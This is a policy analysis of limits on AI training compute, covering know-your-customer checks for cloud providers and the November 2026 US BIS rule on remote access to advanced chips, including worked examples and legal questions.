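| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned |
| More than 10²⁴ FLOP in any run | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |

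Under these rules, the customer with 12 million TPP would need approval for any run longer than nine hours, and training its 70-billion-parameter model would take more than six times the upper limit. Scher and colleagues deliberately set this limit below the training compute of some existing models, such as DeepSeek-V3, which they estimate took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Their definitions address some of the problems with counting computation. Developers can't reduce their total by training with 8-bit numbers, because each 8-bit operation counts in full. Reinforcement learning counts as training, although the draft does not say explicitly whether this includes the computation used to generate answers.

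To enforce the limits, governments would have to place every group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s (about one forty-seventh of 12 million TPP) in a declared and monitored data centre. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, using 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilisation, would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but need two years to reach 10²⁴. They think groups of 10,000 chips or more are fairly easy to find, but that groups of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

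The draft permits inference on monitored chips and allows inspectors to slow the chips, or the links between them, to prevent training. If the inspectors still can't be sure what the chips are doing, the operator has to switch them off, so the proposal protects inference only as long as verification works. A commercial cloud provider would be very reluctant to accept that condition, because it could lose a large service without having done anything wrong.

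Better algorithms would also weaken the limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP could produce a model that would have taken 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the start. They therefore propose restricting research on better training methods and better AI chips as well. These restrictions follow from their aim, but they make the agreement far more demanding than any limit a cloud provider could impose, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

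The calls in September 2026 to slow development of the most advanced models were much less specific. According to a report that month by the news agency ANI, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies admit independent evaluators, the industry coordinate its pace, and governments cooperate globally. As reported, none of these steps included a limit on FLOP, chips or electrical power.

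## Checking customers, adding up their use and acting on a breach

A limit on each customer works only if the provider knows which accounts belong to the same customer. Otherwise, a company that opens a second account under another name can use twice the cap. To apply a region restriction, the provider has to know where the customer or its parent company has its headquarters. Scheduling software can enforce a ceiling on a single job without identifying the customer, but a developer could continue the same training run from a different account. The provider also can't keep a customer who broke a rule from coming back unless it knows who they are.

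In 2023, US law did not require cloud providers to verify their customers' identities before renting them advanced AI chips. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed requiring these checks for the largest customers, an idea taken from banking rules.

### Checks above a threshold

Egan and Heim's scheme would not affect most customers, because the checks apply only above a threshold of total computation. They suggested initially setting the threshold at the amount used to train the leading models of the time, such as GPT-4. GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million to train, so they argued that any company affected could afford the paperwork. The government would review the threshold regularly as training methods improved.

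A customer above the threshold gives the provider its company name, proof of incorporation, registered address, tax number and a list of directors. The provider also identifies the senior staff and the beneficial owners, meaning the people who control the company or own at least 25% of it. The provider records each person's date of birth, nationality, home address and government identity number, and checks what it can against official registers. Egan and Heim also want the provider to confirm that the customer is a legal entity, so that an AI program can't rent chips for itself.

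The customer would also describe in general terms how it will use the chips and name anyone it will sublet them to. The provider would report to the government any customer that matched a high-risk profile. Possible warning signs include unclear funding, owners with strong ties to a country of concern, and a request for far more computing power than the leading models needed.

To tally a customer's use, the provider converts the chip-hours on its bills into FLOP. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. If a customer reaches the threshold without having passed the checks, the provider cuts off its access. Suppose the threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 7 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation:

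| | Customer with 758 H100s | Customer with 16,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Warning at 50% | Day 193 | Day 9 |
| Warning at 80% | Day 309 | Day 15 |
| Threshold | Day 386 | Day 18 |

The smaller customer has 77 days between the second warning and the threshold, but the larger one has less than four days, which is too short to trace a chain of owners through several countries. Egan and Heim reply that customers this large order in advance and negotiate with sales staff, so the provider can finish the checks before it gives them access to any chips. They expect nearly all customers to be either far below the threshold or far above it, so the warnings matter mainly for the few in between.

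The tally overstates the size of any single training run. Egan and Heim say a developer's total use, including experiments, may be two to four times the computation in the final run, and the bills don't separate training from inference. This does little harm when the only consequence is an identity check, because an honest company has probably already given the same documents to its bank. If a government used the same tally to enforce a ban, a developer whose total use was four times its final run could hit a 10²⁵ FLOP limit with a final run of 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

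### The US proposal of January 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security's proposed rule *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would have required American cloud providers to identify every foreign customer, however small, but not American customers whose beneficial owners were all American.

AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and proposals, includes the *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024). Before opening an account for a foreign customer, even for a free trial, a cloud provider would have had to collect the customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and network addresses, along with the names of any beneficial owners. It would have had to keep these records for at least two years after the account closed or the customer last used it. Each provider would also have had to write procedures for customers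 it couldn't identify, including when to restrict or close an account.

The second part of the proposal would have required a provider to report a foreign customer's training run within 15 days if it could produce a large model with dangerous capabilities (Welch and Fist, 2024, *Can BIS Control the Cloud?*). The report would have included the computing power, the expected start and end dates, and the security of the model's weights. But the proposal left the technical conditions to later rules and gave no threshold in FLOP. Its definition of such a model mentioned "at least tens of billions of parameters" and abilities such as helping with cyberattacks, neither of which a provider can check before a training run.

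Foreign resellers, which rent computing power from an American provider and sell it on, would have had to run the same identity checks and report training runs by the same criteria. The American provider would have had to make sure they did. If it knew that a reseller had not corrected a failure, it would have had to end the relationship within 30 days. In 2026, BIS introduced a separate duty to check a customer's customers.

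The proposal was broader than Egan and Heim's scheme but had a larger gap, because it did not cover American developers. Checking everyone is also expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion in 2022 on preventing financial crime, and they hoped a high threshold would spare cloud providers a similar burden.

BIS does not appear to have finalized the proposal. AGORA still listed it as not enacted when collecting the text in March 2025. The identity checks rest on an order that President Trump signed in January 2021, so BIS could presumably revive them. The reports on training runs were based on Executive Order 14110, which is no longer in force, so they would need a new legal basis.

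### Shenzhen University

In August 2024, Reuters reported that Shenzhen University had spent 200,000 yuan, about $28,000, on an AWS account with access to Nvidia A100 and H100 chips, which American companies could not ship to China without a licence. Reuters found the purchase in public procurement records, which showed that the university had bought the service through a Chinese intermediary. AWS said it complied with US law.

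At the $5 per chip-hour used earlier, $28,000 would rent eight H100s for about a month. At 40% utilisation, they would perform about 8 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a thousandth of 10²⁵. Egan and Heim's scheme would not have covered the university, and they accepted such gaps because they thought a few chips gave China no strategic advantage.

If the intermediary was a reseller, the 2024 proposal would have required it to record the university's identity and AWS to make sure it did. Neither would have had to refuse the business, since no rule prohibited it. The case shows that a customer can use a provider's service through an intermediary, but it is little evidence of the scale of such use. Procurement records give the price of a service but not what the customer did with it, and private companies don't publish them.

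### Use divided among several accounts

A customer's use can be spread over affiliated companies, resellers and providers, often for innocent reasons. Subsidiaries have their own budgets, small firms prefer a local reseller, and developers rent from several providers when chips are scarce.

But a breach can go unnoticed when a company divides its use among providers. Suppose the limit is 10²⁵ FLOP and a company uses 4 × 10²⁴ at each of three providers. Its total is 1.2 × 10²⁵, but each provider sees only 40% of the limit, so none sends the first warning. Ansari considers identity checks technically straightforward for a single provider but rates them as still needing engineering work, because providers have no way to coordinate.

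When US law required banks to report cash transactions above $10,000, some customers began splitting their money into smaller amounts to avoid the reports, a practice called structuring. Congress made structuring a crime. A similar law for computing power would let prosecutors charge customers who split their use to stay under a limit, but someone would still have to detect the splitting.

Splitting a training run is harder than splitting a bank deposit, because the chips have to exchange data quickly. A developer would probably have to train at one provider, then move the partly trained model to the next. Recording the speed of computation, as Heim and colleagues suggest, would help reveal this, but would be less useful against a company that trains slowly on modest clusters.

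### Ownership checks, shared registers and reports

Checking ownership is the natural way to account for affiliates. The provider traces each customer to its ultimate parent and adds up the use of all the companies under that parent. Only the provider needs to learn who controls the customer. Egan and Heim hoped that a US rule requiring companies to disclose their owners to the Treasury from January 2024 would make these checks easier, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States.

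Ownership also doesn't reliably show who works together. Volvo Cars and the other companies that Geely owns would share one cap, even if they never worked on the same model, while two companies with no common owner could train a model together. An investor with 20% of a company's shares may or may not control it.

When a customer divides its use among several providers, someone has to combine their records. The providers could do this themselves. Heim and colleagues report that providers already exchange customer information with other companies to prevent fraud and reduce credit risk. But competitors that tell one another what their customers buy may break US antitrust law. American authorities have said that sharing information about cyberattacks is generally acceptable, and Egan and Heim want similar guidance for computing power, or a law that permits the exchange.

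Private set intersection, a cryptographic method, would reduce what the providers reveal. Each provider scrambles its list of customers, and the software compares the scrambled lists so that the providers learn only which names appear on both. This finds customers that rent from two providers under the same name or tax number. It doesn't find affiliates that use different names unless the providers also match the ultimate owners. The providers also need a further step to add up the use.

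The other option is for a regulator to keep the register:

| Remedy | What it reveals | Who learns it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership checks | Who owns and controls a customer | The provider | Companies that act for someone else without common ownership |
| Matching among providers | Which customers rent from several providers | The providers, which compete with one another | Affiliates with different names |
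| Register kept by a regulator | A customer's total use | The regulator | Use at providers outside its jurisdiction |
| Reports of suspected breaches | Details of one customer or job | The regulator | Anything that looks normal to each provider |

Heim and colleagues suggest that providers report to the government only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. This protects confidentiality, but it can't catch a customer who splits its use among providers. In the example with three providers, none has any reason for suspicion, because the customer breaches the limit only when its use of all three is added together.

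A register limited to large customers would be a reasonable compromise. If the limit is 10²⁵ FLOP, providers could report every customer that uses more than 10²⁴ FLOP, which is about 700,000 H100-hours or $3.5 million of rent. The regulator could then add up all three parts of the divided use, while universities and small companies would mostly stay off the register. The register would still be commercially sensitive, since a sudden rise in a developer's use suggests that a new model is coming.

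Foreign governments may object if American companies report customers from their countries to the US government. Heim and colleagues propose that providers report customers from allied countries to those countries' governments, which could then share some of the information with the United States. The arrangement would depend on how quickly each government passed the information on.

### From a warning to closing the account

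Once a provider finds a breach, or something that looks like one, it can choose among several actions:

| Action | Effect on a training run | Effect on an inference service |
|---|---|---|
| Warn the customer | None unless the customer changes its plans | None |
| Refuse more capacity | Continues at the same speed | Can't grow |
| Slow the job or withdraw some chips | Takes longer | Answers slow down, or fewer people can use it |
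| Suspend the job | Stops, but can usually resume from a saved copy | Users lose it at once |
| Close the account | Stops until the customer finds another provider | Users lose it until the customer finds another provider |
| Report to a regulator | None until the regulator acts | None until the regulator acts |

Suspending a training run destroys little work, because the developer can resume from its last saved copy, or checkpoint. In the earlier example of a run of about 10²⁶ FLOP on 48,000 H100s, a developer that saves a checkpoint every hour would lose at most an hour of computation, worth $240,000. The idle time costs more if the provider keeps charging for the chips, with a week's suspension costing the developer about $40 million, or 12% of the price of the run. A provider that suspends a job on weak evidence should probably bear some of that cost.

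An inference service has no equivalent of a checkpoint, because its users lose the service until the developer restarts the model. If the chatbot described earlier were stopped, 4.6 million people who had broken no rule would notice, and some might depend on it for their work. So a provider should normally give notice before it stops an inference service, and give the developer time to move to another provider. The exception is when someone is using the model to do serious harm, because delay may then do more harm than the interruption.

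Slowing a training run is useful when the evidence is uncertain. If a run has 20 days left and the provider halves its speed, the regulator gains 20 extra days to decide, and an innocent developer loses time but can continue. Refusing to supply more capacity is milder still, but it doesn't stop a customer that already has enough chips to finish.

If a provider closes an account but lets the customer download the checkpoint, the customer can continue the training run elsewhere. But a provider that withholds the checkpoint is a private company holding property worth perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars based on its own judgement. A court or regulator should decide who may keep it. Heim and colleagues want formal rules on when a developer may use large amounts of computing power, and a process for appeals.

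The law would also have to allow quick action. According to Heim and colleagues, no US authority could explicitly require a provider in 2024 to stop a foreign customer from training a model that someone might misuse later. The January 2024 proposal would have let the Commerce Department order providers to restrict a foreign customer or a whole country, but only in response to malicious cyber activity. Welch and Fist report that providers would have had 180 days to comply. A customer could complete three 60-day training runs in that time.

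### Why a provider might look away

A provider that enforces a limit gives up revenue. The 10²⁶ FLOP run would bring in nearly $350 million, and a less careful competitor may accept a customer that another provider refuses. Banking history suggests that a legal duty alone doesn't overcome this incentive. Egan and Heim recount that regulators did not enforce US reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. In 1985, a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports across the industry. The same penalty would be about 0.14% of the revenue from the training run, so fines for cloud providers would have to grow with the size of the contract.

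Industry reactions have been mixed. Microsoft called for identity checks on the customers of powerful AI infrastructure, as Egan and Heim note. i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, told the Commerce Department that it had "grave concerns" about the January 2024 proposal and expected it to harm a wide range of companies. The two positions are compatible because Microsoft could easily afford to check a few very large customers, whereas the proposal covered every American company that rented out machines, including small web hosts.

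A provider that owns part of a developer has a deeper conflict of interest, because it gains both rent and a more valuable stake when the developer trains a larger model. In 2024, Heim and colleagues pointed to the close financial ties between Microsoft and OpenAI and between Amazon and Anthropic, and warned that companies with such ties have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports. They suggested rules to keep the provider and developer sufficiently independent, and possibly limits on the partnerships themselves.

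A provider that competes with its customer may be too strict or may misuse what it learns. The January 2024 proposal would have required providers to report on a customer's training practices. Welch and Fist ask whether a French AI laboratory would want its American cloud provider, often a direct competitor, to know what kind of model it was developing. The customer could send these details directly to the regulator, and the provider would then only have to confirm how many chips the customer used and for how many hours.

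A provider risks a lawsuit if it suspends an innocent customer and a government fine if it ignores a guilty one. US law shields banks from lawsuits for reporting suspicious activity, and a similar law would make cloud providers more willing to report in good faith. However, a provider that can't be sued for reporting but can be fined for staying silent will report almost anything unusual, so the regulator would receive many reports about harmless jobs. The protection could reasonably be narrower for suspensions than for reports, because a mistaken suspension does much more damage.

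Audits are meant for cases where a provider doesn't want to find violations. Under the January 2024 proposal, providers would have certified their identity checks every year and stated how many foreign customers they had failed to identify. The Commerce Department could also have requested an audit. Heim and colleagues also suggest spot checks, a register of advanced chips, and licences that a provider could lose. Egan and Heim suggest rewards for employees who report violations.

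An auditor could use a chip register to check whether a provider's reports are complete. For example, a provider with 100,000 H100s can supply 876 million chip-hours in a year. If its reports account for 700 million and the chips were idle 5% of the time, about 132 million chip-hours are missing, enough for nearly two training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. The comparison can't show who used the missing hours. The provider could also exaggerate the idle time, so the auditor would need its electricity bills as well. Even a regulator with little technical expertise could ask about the missing hours, which is useful because Egan and Heim expect regulators to know far less at first than the companies they supervise.

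## The United States remote-access rule of November 2026

In November 2026, BIS made much of the checking that researchers had proposed for cloud providers a legal duty, but only for data centres outside the United States. Its remote-access rule combines a capacity cap, a region restriction and a workload exclusion. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre that will give covered companies more than 12 million TPP of computing power (about 758 H100s). A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China. Shipments to five countries need a licence regardless of who uses the chips, unless the recipient is American. Computing power used only to recommend products or content is exempt from the cap.

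The rule is an interim final rule, so it took effect at once, but BIS may still revise it and is accepting comments until mid-January 2027.

### From the 2009 opinion to the 2026 rule

In January 2009, BIS advised that renting out computing power is not an export. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) reports that BIS reaffirmed this advice in 2014 and took the same view of software that foreigners could use over a network but not download.

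The October 2023 licence requirement for chips "for an entity" headquartered in a covered country is in § 744.23(a)(3) of the Export Administration Regulations. BIS did not say whether a Malaysian data centre that buys chips to rent them to a Chinese company is buying them "for" that company.

Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* explains that the AI Diffusion Rule moved the license requirement for the most powerful chips out of § 744.23. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, companies could reasonably wonder whether the requirement had lapsed too. BIS clarified a year later, in guidance of 31 May 2026, that the requirement still applied to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5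 and Macau* (2026). As both law firms describe it, the guidance was about companies that receive chips and did not address those that rent them.

The Commerce Department had meanwhile dropped a broader replacement, a draft rule on global access to AI chips. It sent the draft to other agencies in late February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March without giving a reason, according to Freifeld (2026), *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports*.

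In January 2026, the House voted 369 to 22 to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which was meant to address renting directly. The bill would require foreign entities to get a BIS licence to use controlled items over a network, according to Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Bill Analysis* (2026). Lawler offered the text again in June as an amendment to a larger bill (*Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). WilmerHale notes that the Act had still not become law when BIS issued its own rule in November.

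The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) therefore relied on its existing powers. According to its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. WilmerHale reads this unusual statement as a sign that the agencies had disagreed about whether to issue the rule at all. "Super intelligence," which appears throughout the rule, is the current administration's term for AI.

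### When a supplier needs a licence

The cap, in new § 744.24 of the regulations, applies only to the computing power that covered companies can use, at one site or across linked sites, regardless of the data centre's size. An operator with 50,000 H100s can rent 700 of them to a Chinese company and the rest to European companies without a licence under this section.

Law firms describe the covered companies differently. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) includes entities located in a covered country, or owned or controlled by anyone there. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes narrower wording, which depends on where the company or its ultimate parent is headquartered. A German company's branch office in Shanghai would be covered under Jones Day's description but not under the quoted text.

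The broader description probably comes from a note to § 744.24 about customer checks. Suppliers must find out whether people or companies in covered countries directly or indirectly own or control any of a data centre's customers. An American start-up with a large Chinese investor might therefore come up in the checks without being a covered company. Holland & Knight thinks the note may also widen the meaning of "ultimate parent" to include control without majority ownership, so a careful supplier would ask a lawyer about such a customer.

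It is also unclear whether the cap applies to each covered company separately or to all of them combined. WilmerHale describes BIS as counting the access that covered "companies" receive, which suggests a combined total. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) refers to computing power for "a" company and advises operators to keep a tally for each customer group. If a data centre rents 400 H100s to each of two unrelated Chinese companies, a combined count puts it over the threshold, while separate counts put each company at about half the threshold.

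### What suppliers and operators must find out

A supplier needs a licence only if it has "knowledge" of the restricted use, which under US export law includes awareness that the use is highly probable. The supplier must also obtain the results of the data centre's customer checks and be able to show them to BIS. If the data centre refuses to answer or can't, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a restricted use, unless the supplier can resolve the doubt before shipping.

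This deals with part of the incentive problem in customer checks, because an operator that prefers not to know who its customers are will have trouble buying chips. But the pressure is strongest before a sale, and an operator that doesn't need more chips has less reason to cooperate. The supplier also relies mainly on the operator's documents, because a chip maker in California cannot independently see who logs in to a data centre in Johor.

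Operators have to look beyond their direct customers. According to Holland & Knight, BIS explains in the rule's introduction that "for an entity" covers a customer from another country that trains models for a covered company, takes part in such training or provides models to such a company. The rule therefore covers the Singaporean company in the earlier table, which trains a model for a Chinese client, even though it has no Chinese owner.

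The words about providing models could apply much more broadly. Suppose a French developer trains a model on 10,000 H100s in Sweden and later sells access to a Chinese car maker. On a literal reading, the developer is providing a model to a covered company. If all its chips count, this one ordinary sale puts the data centre about 13 times over the threshold. BIS could avoid this by counting only the computing power used for the Chinese customer, but then suppliers and operators would need a way to divide the computing power used in training among everyone who later uses the model.

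An operator also needs authorisation if it starts serving covered companies above the threshold after its chips arrive, because BIS treats the change of use as a transfer. National Law Review explains that a supplier who ships without a licence must warn the recipient of this requirement in advance. WilmerHale adds that the authorisation requirement applies to operators that had no part in importing the chips, and that American-owned operators abroad are not exempt.

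Building the chips into foreign servers doesn't remove them from the rule. US export law often exempts foreign products that contain only a small share of American parts, under what is called the *de minimis* exemption. BIS has ruled out this exemption for anyone who has reason to know that the chips will be put to a restricted use.

A licence may not be hard to get. According to Katten, BIS will decide applications under § 744.24 case by case, whereas it applies a presumption of refusal to most direct sales of advanced chips to covered companies. BIS could therefore let a Chinese company rent chips in Malaysia that the company could not buy. If BIS grants many of these licences, 12 million TPP will be less a cap than a threshold for government supervision.

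### Ninety days for existing services

Operators that already provided covered companies with computing power above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Counting from 19 November 2026, the period ends on 17 February 2027. An operator could have to stop if BIS is still reviewing its application then.

The delay protects operators from having to break contracts overnight, but a covered company that was halfway through a large training run in November may well be able to finish it. At 40% utilisation, a company that already rents 16,000 H100s could perform about 4.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, nearly five times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

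### The exclusion for recommender systems

A recommender system chooses what to show each user, such as the next video or a list of shoes. BIS has excluded computing power for these systems if they are "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest commercial products, services or content. According to Katten, a system that generates anything new, such as text, images or software, does not qualify. The supplier has to report the customer, the aggregate TPP and the customer checks to BIS.

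BIS presumably wanted to spare Chinese-owned shopping and video apps that serve customers in other countries. These services use many accelerators, but their recommendation models do little to help design a weapon. The exclusion depends on a job's purpose and has no size limit, so an operator could in principle rent 100,000 H100s to a Chinese retailer for recommendations.

Verifying a job's purpose is harder than counting chips. Companies both train and run recommender models, so a classifier that separates training from inference can't determine whether a job qualifies. A provider would need to recognise what kind of model is running. Researchers did something closer to this with the MIT dataset described earlier, identifying a neural network's design from chip readings, but those jobs ran on much older chips and their owners weren't trying to hide anything. In practice, the exclusion probably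 depends on what customers declare.

Even with an honest customer, it could be unclear whether the exclusion for recommender systems covers a mixed service. Suppose a retailer uses 790 H100s for recommendations and ten to write product descriptions. Holland & Knight describes the exclusion as applying to computing power provided exclusively for recommender systems, so only the ten chips used for descriptions would count. WilmerHale describes it as requiring the data centre to provide computing power only for such a system, so all 800 might count, in which case the operator would need a licence.

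The rule's introduction also conflicts with its binding text. Katten points out that the introduction gives operators serving recommender systems 90 days before they need a licence, while the binding text excludes them without a time limit. Binding text normally prevails, but a company with a large contract at stake would be wise to ask BIS.

### Licences for five countries

The region restriction covers Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that chips will end up with forbidden users. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a listed country or transfer them within one. The requirement has no minimum total processing performance (TPP) and does not depend on the chips' use, so it covers shipments to a Brazilian hospital as well as to a data centre with Chinese customers. BIS decides case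 by case and considers how well the country enforces export controls and cooperates with American officials.

Recipients headquartered in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there, are exempt if the exporter reports to BIS every month. Each report lists the parties, their ultimate parents, any further users, the type of chip, the number shipped and the TPP. If exporters report accurately, BIS will get something close to the chip register that Heim and colleagues proposed, but only for American companies in five countries.

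The exemption does not cover renting. An American operator can bring 5,000 H100s into Johor without a licence for the destination, but it still needs a licence under § 744.24 to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese developer.

Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for certain approved companies, while other law firms name only the five countries. The practical difference may be small, since Mondaq reported in 2025 that exporters already needed a licence to ship advanced chips to most of the Middle East.

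Limits on renting and smuggling chips would not have stopped Chinese companies from having their own designs made abroad, so BIS also tightened the rules for chip factories. According to National Law Review, a foreign factory now has fewer ways to show that a Chinese-designed chip falls outside the controls.

### The older test of 50%

BIS also announced an interpretation of the 2023 provision, which sets a second limit on renting. BIS considers a shipment of chips to be "for" a covered company if that company buys them, directly or indirectly, or is the exclusive or primary remote user of the data centre. A primary user accounts for more than 50% of the data centre's total computing power.

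This test depends on a share, so a very small operator can exceed the limit while a very large one stays under it. An operator that owns 100 H100s and rents 60 to a Chinese company is over the limit with about 950,000 TPP, less than a tenth of the 12 million threshold in § 744.24. An operator with 100,000 H100s could rent 40,000 to the same company and pass the test, even though those chips total about 633 million TPP, or 53 times that threshold. Together, the two tests are much stricter than either alone.

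### Three data centres

Suppose three operators in Sweden each own 2,000 H100s and rent some of them to one Chinese company. The first rents out 700 at a single site. The second has two linked sites and rents out 400 at each. The third rents out 800, which the company uses only to recommend products.

| Operator | Computing power for the Chinese company | Share of the operator's chips | Licence under § 744.24? |
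|---|---|---|---|
| 700 H100s at one site | 11.1 million TPP | 35% | No |
| 400 H100s at each of two linked sites | 12.7 million TPP | 40% | Yes |
| 800 H100s for recommendations only | 12.7 million TPP | 40% | No, if the supplier reports to BIS |

The first operator is close to the limit. If it replaced the 700 H100s with 700 B300s, the total would rise to 37.8 million TPP and it would need a licence for the same customer. The data centre's total size also matters. If the operator owned only 1,000 H100s, the Chinese company would have 70% of them, and BIS would consider the chips subject to the 2023 provision despite the low TPP.

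The second operator is about 6% over the threshold if the customer can use its two sites as one pool. If the sites run separately, each provides only 6.3 million TPP and neither needs a licence. The supplier has to find out which case applies before it ships, so it must ask how the operator has set up its network as well as who its customers are.

The third operator keeps its exemption only while the customer runs nothing but recommendations. The exclusion is also part of § 744.24, so it may not protect an operator under the 50% test if the retailer uses most of the data centre.

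If the same operators were in Malaysia and not American-owned, their suppliers would need a licence for every one of the 2,000 chips. None of these requirements would apply in Virginia.

### Does BIS have the authority?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS power over the export, re-export and transfer of items, but renting out a computer is a service. WilmerHale doubts that the statute supports every part of the rule and notes that BIS had itself urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed the extra power. The bill would provide that power by defining remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from a different location.

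For new shipments, BIS has a good argument that it is controlling the export of a physical chip based on how someone will use it, much as it has long done for equipment that could help build missiles. A supplier that knows about a restricted use therefore has little basis to object that nothing is being exported.

For chips already abroad, BIS has to rely on treating a change of use as a transfer. US export law defines a transfer within a foreign country to include a change in an item's end use. But an operator could argue, perhaps successfully, that it has always rented out computing power and has merely found a new customer.

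The 90-day requirement for existing services has the weakest legal basis. An operator that has served the same Chinese company since 2024 has not exported anything or changed how it uses its chips. WilmerHale points out that BIS does not identify which prohibition makes a licence necessary here, or define the "significant" computing power that triggers the requirement.

BIS's support for the Act, together with the opinions of 2009 and 2014, suggests that BIS used to understand the law differently. Its support doesn't prove that it lacked the power, since agencies often ask Congress to confirm powers they think they have in order to avoid lawsuits.

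The courts may never settle the matter. The 2018 Act exempts BIS from most of the usual grounds for challenging an agency's rules, so an operator would probably have to show that BIS had exceeded its powers altogether. An operator that needs Nvidia's next generation of chips also has a strong commercial reason to comply, even if its lawyers doubt that the rule is lawful.

### Was renting already restricted?

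BIS claims that the 50% test is not new. According to Holland & Knight, BIS maintains in the rule's introduction that the 2023 provision was never limited to companies that receive the chips. BIS advises anyone who has violated the provision under this interpretation to report themselves. If BIS is right, some of the data centres that trained Chinese models in 2024 and 2025 may have received their chips illegally.

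There is a reasonable case for BIS's reading. If a Malaysian company orders 10,000 chips because Alibaba has agreed to rent all of them, it is natural to say the chips are for Alibaba. The reading is also compatible with the 2009 opinion, because that opinion concerned the company that provides the computing service, while BIS's claim concerns the company that ships the chips.

However, BIS gave exporters little reason to expect this interpretation. The phrase "for an entity" does not suggest a limit of exactly 50%. BIS's policy statement of May 2025 required a licence for training Chinese companies' models only if the supplier knew of a military use, which would have been a strange condition if this business already needed a licence whenever a Chinese company was the main user. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) reports that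 BIS calls the new rule a logical extension of existing controls, which also fits poorly with the claim that the old controls already covered much of the same activity.

BIS's interpretation is therefore a plausible reading of the words, but it would be unfair to base penalties on it. A supplier that relied on the earlier guidance would have a good argument that it had no notice. It would still have to decide whether to report itself, and doing so could bring a penalty for conduct that a court might have found lawful.

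### Data centres inside the United States

The rule leaves out data centres inside the United States, which is a serious gap if its purpose is to deny computing power to Chinese developers. A developer that loses access to 16,000 H100s in Johor could still carry out its training run by renting the same number in Virginia, provided an American company will supply them.

The gap is less serious if the purpose is to supervise Chinese developers and cut off dangerous projects. American authorities can search a data centre in Virginia and give its operator orders directly. Heim and Egan favoured renting in 2023 partly because the United States could end it at any time. But this advantage depends on knowing who the customers are, and BIS does not appear to have finalised its 2024 proposal to make American providers identify their foreign customers. The rule therefore leaves data centres in the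 United States with the least checking, although the government would find it easiest to enforce there. Congress could close the gap with the Remote Access Security Act, because its definition of remote access does not require the chip to have left the country.

### First effects

At the start of December 2026, the rule had been in force for less than two weeks and existing services still had more than two months to obtain licences, so almost everything written about its effects by then was prediction.

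Nvidia's sales policy is the clearest sign of a change in behaviour. The company reportedly refuses to sell to operators that rent more than half of their chips to Chinese companies. A refusal by the main supplier could work faster than any penalty, because an operator that can't buy new chips will soon lose customers to one that can. The limit matches BIS's 50% test, and a supplier can apply it without measuring TPP. But it does not ensure compliance with § 744.24. An operator that rents 40,000 of its 100,000 H100s to a Chinese company would pass Nvidia's test and still be far above 12 million TPP.

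Covered companies could lose access to a large amount of computing power. The Institute for Progress estimated that Chinese companies would be renting the equivalent of 1 million H100s by the end of 2026. They couldn't realistically keep that much without licences by renting in smaller amounts, because they would need more than 1,300 unconnected sites, each just below the threshold, and no site could support a leading training run. ChinaTalk, in the title of its November 2026 analysis, put the value of remote access at six months of AI lead, but this estimate came from a model and was made before anyone had lost access.

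The actual loss depends on decisions that BIS and the companies have yet to make. BIS may grant licences to existing operators. Chinese developers may move to American data centres, or train on Chinese-made chips and accept smaller clusters. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly trained their latest models abroad, so they have more to lose than DeepSeek, which could train on chips it already had in China.

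Changes in chip shipments to Malaysia or Singapore won't be enough to measure the rule's effect. Shipments could fall because BIS is slow to process licences for the five countries, even if Chinese developers keep all the computing power they already rent. Much better evidence would come from the licences BIS grants to existing operators by 17 February 2027 and the clusters that unlicensed operators withdraw from Chinese customers.

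## What the limits cost legitimate users

Most customers who rent AI chips aren't training the largest models and have no connection to the countries that worry the US government. A limit can still cost them time, money or privacy. The costs fall on different people, and the evidence for some is much better than for others:

| Cost | Who bears it | Evidence in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Refused or delayed capacity | Customers who wait, and operators with no chips to rent out | Individual accounts of refused quotas; forecasts for the November 2026 rule |
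| Paperwork | Providers, which pass on some of the expense | What banks spend on similar checks |
| Exposure of confidential work | Customers | The duties in the rule |
| Higher prices | All customers | Forecasts |
| Fewer providers | Customers, and local operators that lose business | The wording of the US exemption; forecasts of its effect |
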